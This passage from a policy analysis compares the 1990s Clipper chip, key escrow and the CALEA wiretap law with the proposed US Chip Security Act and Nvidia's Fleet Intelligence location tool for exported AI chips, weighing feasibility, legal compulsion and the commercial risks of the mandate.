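Nobody has measured an effect of the Chinese regulator's accusation separately from the effects of the export limits, the official pressure on buyers and China's industrial policy. But the episode shows that a foreign government can use an American proposal against American chips before Congress has passed it. Congress was still debating the Chip Security Act when the regulator cited lawmakers' demands for tracking, and according to Nvidia, the H20 had no tracking feature.

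### Buyers outside China

The commercial risk of a location mandate lies mainly in countries where American companies can still sell, such as those of Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia, since the United States already bars or restricts sales of the best chips to Chinese customers. CSIS expects some of these buyers to prefer suppliers whose governments impose no such feature. Industry made a similar forecast in the 1990s, and nobody seems to have tested either one.

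Buyers who refused a chip with a government feature would need another supplier, and AI chips are harder to replace than encryption was in the 1990s. Back then, a foreign company could buy encryption from dozens of suppliers, and a small firm could write a competing program. An advanced AI chip takes years to design, and very few factories can make one. Customers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. These obstacles would probably keep most buyers with American suppliers for a while, but they would not stop a government from funding an alternative it expected to need later.

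Baker's idea for Turkey could be adapted to AI chips by letting the host country, or an independent company it trusted, run the landmark servers and report only suspicious results to Washington. That might reassure a buyer who objected to American officials receiving the data. But American officials would then depend on the host country's honesty, which would be a bad arrangement wherever they suspected local officials of helping smugglers.

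The countries that came under US licensing in November 2026, including Malaysia and Singapore, could provide better evidence than either side's forecast. If the Commerce Department approved chips with a location check faster than the same chips without one, buyers' choices would show how long they were willing to wait to avoid the check.

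## Does legal compulsion change the outcome?

Clipper was voluntary for the public. Companies didn't have to build the chip into their telephones, nobody had to buy one that contained it, and anyone in the United States could lawfully encrypt calls another way. Its failure is therefore evidence about a government feature that people could refuse. The Chip Security Act would make a check compulsory for advanced AI chips sold abroad, and foreign buyers could refuse it only by going without American chips.

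### How the government promoted Clipper without a mandate

The government used its own purchases and export permission to promote key escrow. Its order for AT&T's telephones changed the product but could not make private customers want it. Export permission affected many more companies, and Blaze calls the export rules the government's main leverage.

Under the export rules, a manufacturer that disliked Clipper could sell weak encryption or none, and the police could still listen to those calls. The rules therefore probably did more than Clipper to keep wiretaps working in the 1990s. They did so by leaving honest users poorly protected, which was the problem the White House had said Clipper would solve.

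### From key escrow to key recovery

After Clipper, the administration tried to keep its access to keys while giving up the features that people disliked most. In August 1995 it offered to let companies export encryption software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved custodians, which could be private firms, held copies of the keys. The offer required no special chip or secret cipher. A 64-bit key has nearly 17 million times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, the usual export limit at the time.

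The limit on key length was hard to justify to customers, since investigators who could get a key from a custodian did not need it to be short. Foreign companies could sell products with longer keys and no escrow, and American software companies rejected the offer.

By October 1996, officials were calling key escrow "key recovery." For two years from January 1997, a company could export products with 56-bit keys if it committed to developing key recovery. After that, it would be allowed to export them only if they included key recovery. This was closer to compulsion, though only for exporters.

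The plan had two weaknesses. Eleven cryptographers pointed out in 1997 that nobody had shown how to run a recovery system on the scale the government wanted. The reward for companies, permission to export 56-bit products, was also losing its value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation demonstrated a machine, built for less than $250,000, that found a 56-bit DES key in under three days. Two months later the administration let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery.

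Some officials also wanted a domestic mandate, including the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, who argued for one in 1997. That September, the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill requiring that encryption products sold in the United States from 2000 let investigators with a court order read messages immediately. The full House never voted on it, and another House committee voted down a similar proposal the same month. The people who had told NIST in 1993 that a voluntary standard might be a first step were right that officials would ask for more, but Congress did not pass a mandate.

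In January 2000, new export rules let companies sell mass-market products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. Officials then had little left to offer in exchange for escrow, and Blaze dates the final end of key escrow to this rule change. Encryption gradually became part of ordinary products and software.

### Did investigators lose their wiretaps?

Blaze tested law enforcement's warnings about encryption against the official annual report on legal wiretaps, which since 2002 has also counted the cases in which encryption kept investigators from getting evidence. In 2010, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it did not prevent them from getting the evidence in any of the six.

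Blaze explains that encryption protects a message mainly while it travels. The readable text, or the key to it, usually also exists on a computer that investigators can reach openly or in secret. Encryption is therefore very good at preventing mass interception, but does much less to protect one person the police have singled out. He thinks encryption pushed investigators towards more reliable and accountable methods.

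His figures came just before the federal courts first recorded wiretaps that encryption had defeated, in their report for 2012. By 2019 there were several hundred a year, out of roughly 3,000 wiretaps, as messaging services that encrypt everything between users' phones became popular. Officials had predicted this loss in 1993, but it took nearly twenty years to appear in the courts' count.

The count is a poor measure of the damage to investigations, and it cannot show how many crimes went unsolved. It can understate the damage because an investigator who knows that a suspect uses an encrypted service may never apply for a wiretap, and because the report leaves out foreign-intelligence taps and locked phones that the police have seized. It can also overstate the damage, since a wiretap that yields no readable messages may still show who contacted whom, and the police may later get the same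 messages from a phone or an informant.

### A wiretap law that lasted

In October 1994, eight months after the government approved the Clipper standard, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The law, which is still in force, requires telephone companies to build their networks so that they can isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to investigators who have a court order.

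CALEA succeeded where Clipper failed partly because every American telephone company had to comply, so customers could not switch to one that had not. Most people never knew the feature was there. The government also had fairly few companies to supervise, all of them in the United States and already regulated. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment.

The law was also narrower than Clipper. A telephone company had to decrypt a call only if it had supplied the encryption and had the information needed to undo it. Customers remained free to encrypt their own calls. The law preserved investigators' existing access to ordinary telephone lines but did not address the problem that the government had designed Clipper to solve.

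In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the wiretapping requirements of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act to broadband companies and to Internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. This is a better example than Clipper for opponents of chip controls who expect a narrow mandate to widen.

The security record is worse than the compliance record. In 2004 and 2005, intruders took over the interception software built into Vodafone's network in Greece and tapped about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. CALEA did not apply there, but the software did the same job. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telecommunications companies and copied, among other things, information covered by court-ordered law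 enforcement requests.

Those companies held other valuable records, so hackers would have had reasons to attack them even without CALEA. But the interception systems gave an intruder a list of people the police were interested in. The legal mandate put the feature in every network but did not make it safer. A location check in an AI chip would hold less sensitive information than a wiretap system, but a stronger control might not.

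### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version of the Act on 15 May 2025. The findings in that first text, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025), presented the mechanisms as a way to detect smuggling that could also lead to larger and faster shipments to friendly countries.

Under the version that Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have to study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and finish them within a year. From then on, each covered chip sold abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had diverted the chip to a forbidden destination.

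The mechanism would not have to be a feature of the chip. The text lists three possibilities:

- periodic inspections or stocktaking at the data centre
- regular statements from a trusted company, normally an American one, that it controls the chips and can account for them all
- timed replies to a landmark server, using software or firmware

The department could accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies. It would also have to explain how the rules would work in countries with strict laws on privacy or on where companies store data.

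The duty falls on the company that designs a chip, such as Nvidia, not on a factory that only manufactures it. Chips inside the United States are exempt. A breach would count as a violation of the main export-control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

The government's costs look modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put them at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. That estimate excludes spending by chip companies and their customers. NIST had expected Clipper's escrow system to cost more than $12 million a year.

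Congress has weakened the bill since 2025. Rehman compared the first text with the one that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, and the June text went further:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Rule for reporting failed checks to the export bureau | Due in 180 days | Due in one year | Optional |
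| First study of stronger mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years | Due in two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that officials find appropriate | Officials must require them | Officials may require them | Officials may require them |

Rehman assumes that the chip industry's lobbying explains the longer deadlines, but offers no direct evidence. If the June text became law in December 2026, the first requirement might not take effect until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not come until December 2030, since officials would have two years for the first study and another two to act on it.

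The Commerce Secretary could also waive the requirements after consulting three other departments. The Secretary would have to find that the requirements placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips free of such rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The waiver addresses the fear of losing foreign customers, which helped to end key escrow, but many of those customers might already have left by the time officials could prove the loss.

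### Whether the Act reaches beyond location

The first requirement is in one way narrower than a location mandate, because a company might satisfy it with inspections, without installing tracking software. The studies are broader. The first study would look for ways to tell whether someone has illegally diverted *or accessed* a chip. "Accessed" could cover customers in China who rent chips abroad, which no location check could detect.

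The later study would go further, covering methods of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. The department could then require stronger mechanisms without asking Congress again. The June text does not contain the phrase "workload verification methods", to which Mike Flynn of ITI objected, but a mechanism that detected unauthorised use might still have to report something about what the chip was doing.

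The Act would require officials to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity, and to study whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities. It also states that it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch. These restraints make a sudden move to a kill switch unlikely under this Act, but they leave a future Commerce Secretary considerable room to require features that go further than a location check but stop short of a kill switch.

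### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 China objected to a plan to add three export-control measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

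By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach three bills to the defense bill and that Scott's was the final approval needed. The most prominent, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

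Also on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Scott's committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). After that, opponents could hardly deny that smuggling was happening, though they could still dispute the remedy.

At the start of December, the Act was likely to pass but was not yet law. Negotiators had not released the final text, which might differ from the June version.

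### Is the requirement feasible?

Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him that the tracking requirements are feasible, which conflicts with the Semiconductor Industry Association's objection that they are new, untested and perhaps infeasible. In a 12 November interview with *MIT Technology Review*, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), he said Nvidia's representatives reacted during technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this."

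Foster's account is secondhand, and he wants the bill to pass. He said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. It is also unclear what "this" included. Nvidia's engineers could easily believe they can estimate a chip's location without believing the method would defeat a determined smuggler.

Still, the industry's objection is hard to sustain against the bill as written. Inspections and company statements are not new or untested, and the June text calls only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. A better objection is that the feasible methods may not catch enough smugglers to justify their cost.

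Foster also told the magazine that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips. His support for the Chip Security Act therefore did not mean he had given up his earlier plan for chips that would not start in the wrong place. Congress would have to vote separately on a licence requirement, but people who predict that a location mandate will lead to something stronger can now cite a cosponsor's plans as evidence.

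### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's free location tool, Fleet Intelligence, dates from December 2025. Martin describes it as a managed service with open-source code. Customers can also use it to monitor their chips' condition and check cryptographically that nobody has altered the system. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen.

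Using the tool was optional for customers until late 2026. On 30 November NVIDIA said it would require "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use the tool in audits by the Commerce Department's export bureau. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported the requirement the next day, two days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate.

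Voltgrid News noted that the company gave no start date. The company also said it would keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery, so it does not seem to consider the software sufficient. At least until the requirement takes effect, the software is least likely to cover smugglers' chips.

### When optional software becomes a condition of sale

In 2025 Nvidia defended location software by saying that the customer chose to install it. That defence does not fit the new requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes joining the monitoring programme as a condition of official partner status. A cloud company in Malaysia will still install the software itself, but Nvidia will require it to. A provider that refused would break no law, but it could lose its standing with the main supplier of the chips its business depends on.

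| Arrangement | Who requires it | What a customer gives up by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper telephone | Nobody | An encrypted telephone |
| Fleet Intelligence as introduced in 2025 | Nobody | A free monitoring tool |
| Fleet Intelligence for non-US neoclouds | Nvidia | Partner status, and perhaps its supply of chips |
| Mechanism under the Chip Security Act | The US government | Lawful purchase of advanced American AI chips |

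The last two may differ little in practice for a small cloud company. AT&T's recall of the DES telephones also removed a choice without any law. But AT&T's customers still had ordinary telephones, while a company that rents out AI chips has no business without them.

A legal mandate would still differ from Nvidia's condition in important ways. It would cover AMD and other American designers, so Nvidia would not lose customers to a domestic rival with looser rules. Officials would have to consult the public and publish the regulations, whereas Nvidia can change its terms as it likes. A law would also let the government check a chip's location itself and keep a register of who had it. Under Nvidia's arrangement, the customer uses the tool to answer an audit, so the customer and Nvidia have more control over what officials see.

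Nvidia's decision also weakens its objection to compulsion, which was most of its remaining case against a location mandate. The company can still consistently oppose off switches and controls built into the hardware. It can also argue that it should decide which customers need checking, but that argument is about who controls the requirement, not about backdoors.

Some customers seem ready to accept the software if they get something for it. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia. He told Martin that if a promise to use Fleet Intelligence helped customers win approval for their chips, "by all means, we're going to do it." He also worried that the new export rules for Malaysia and its neighbours were "vilifying an entire region". His customers already needed licences to buy the chips, and a location check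 appealed to him as a way to speed up approval.
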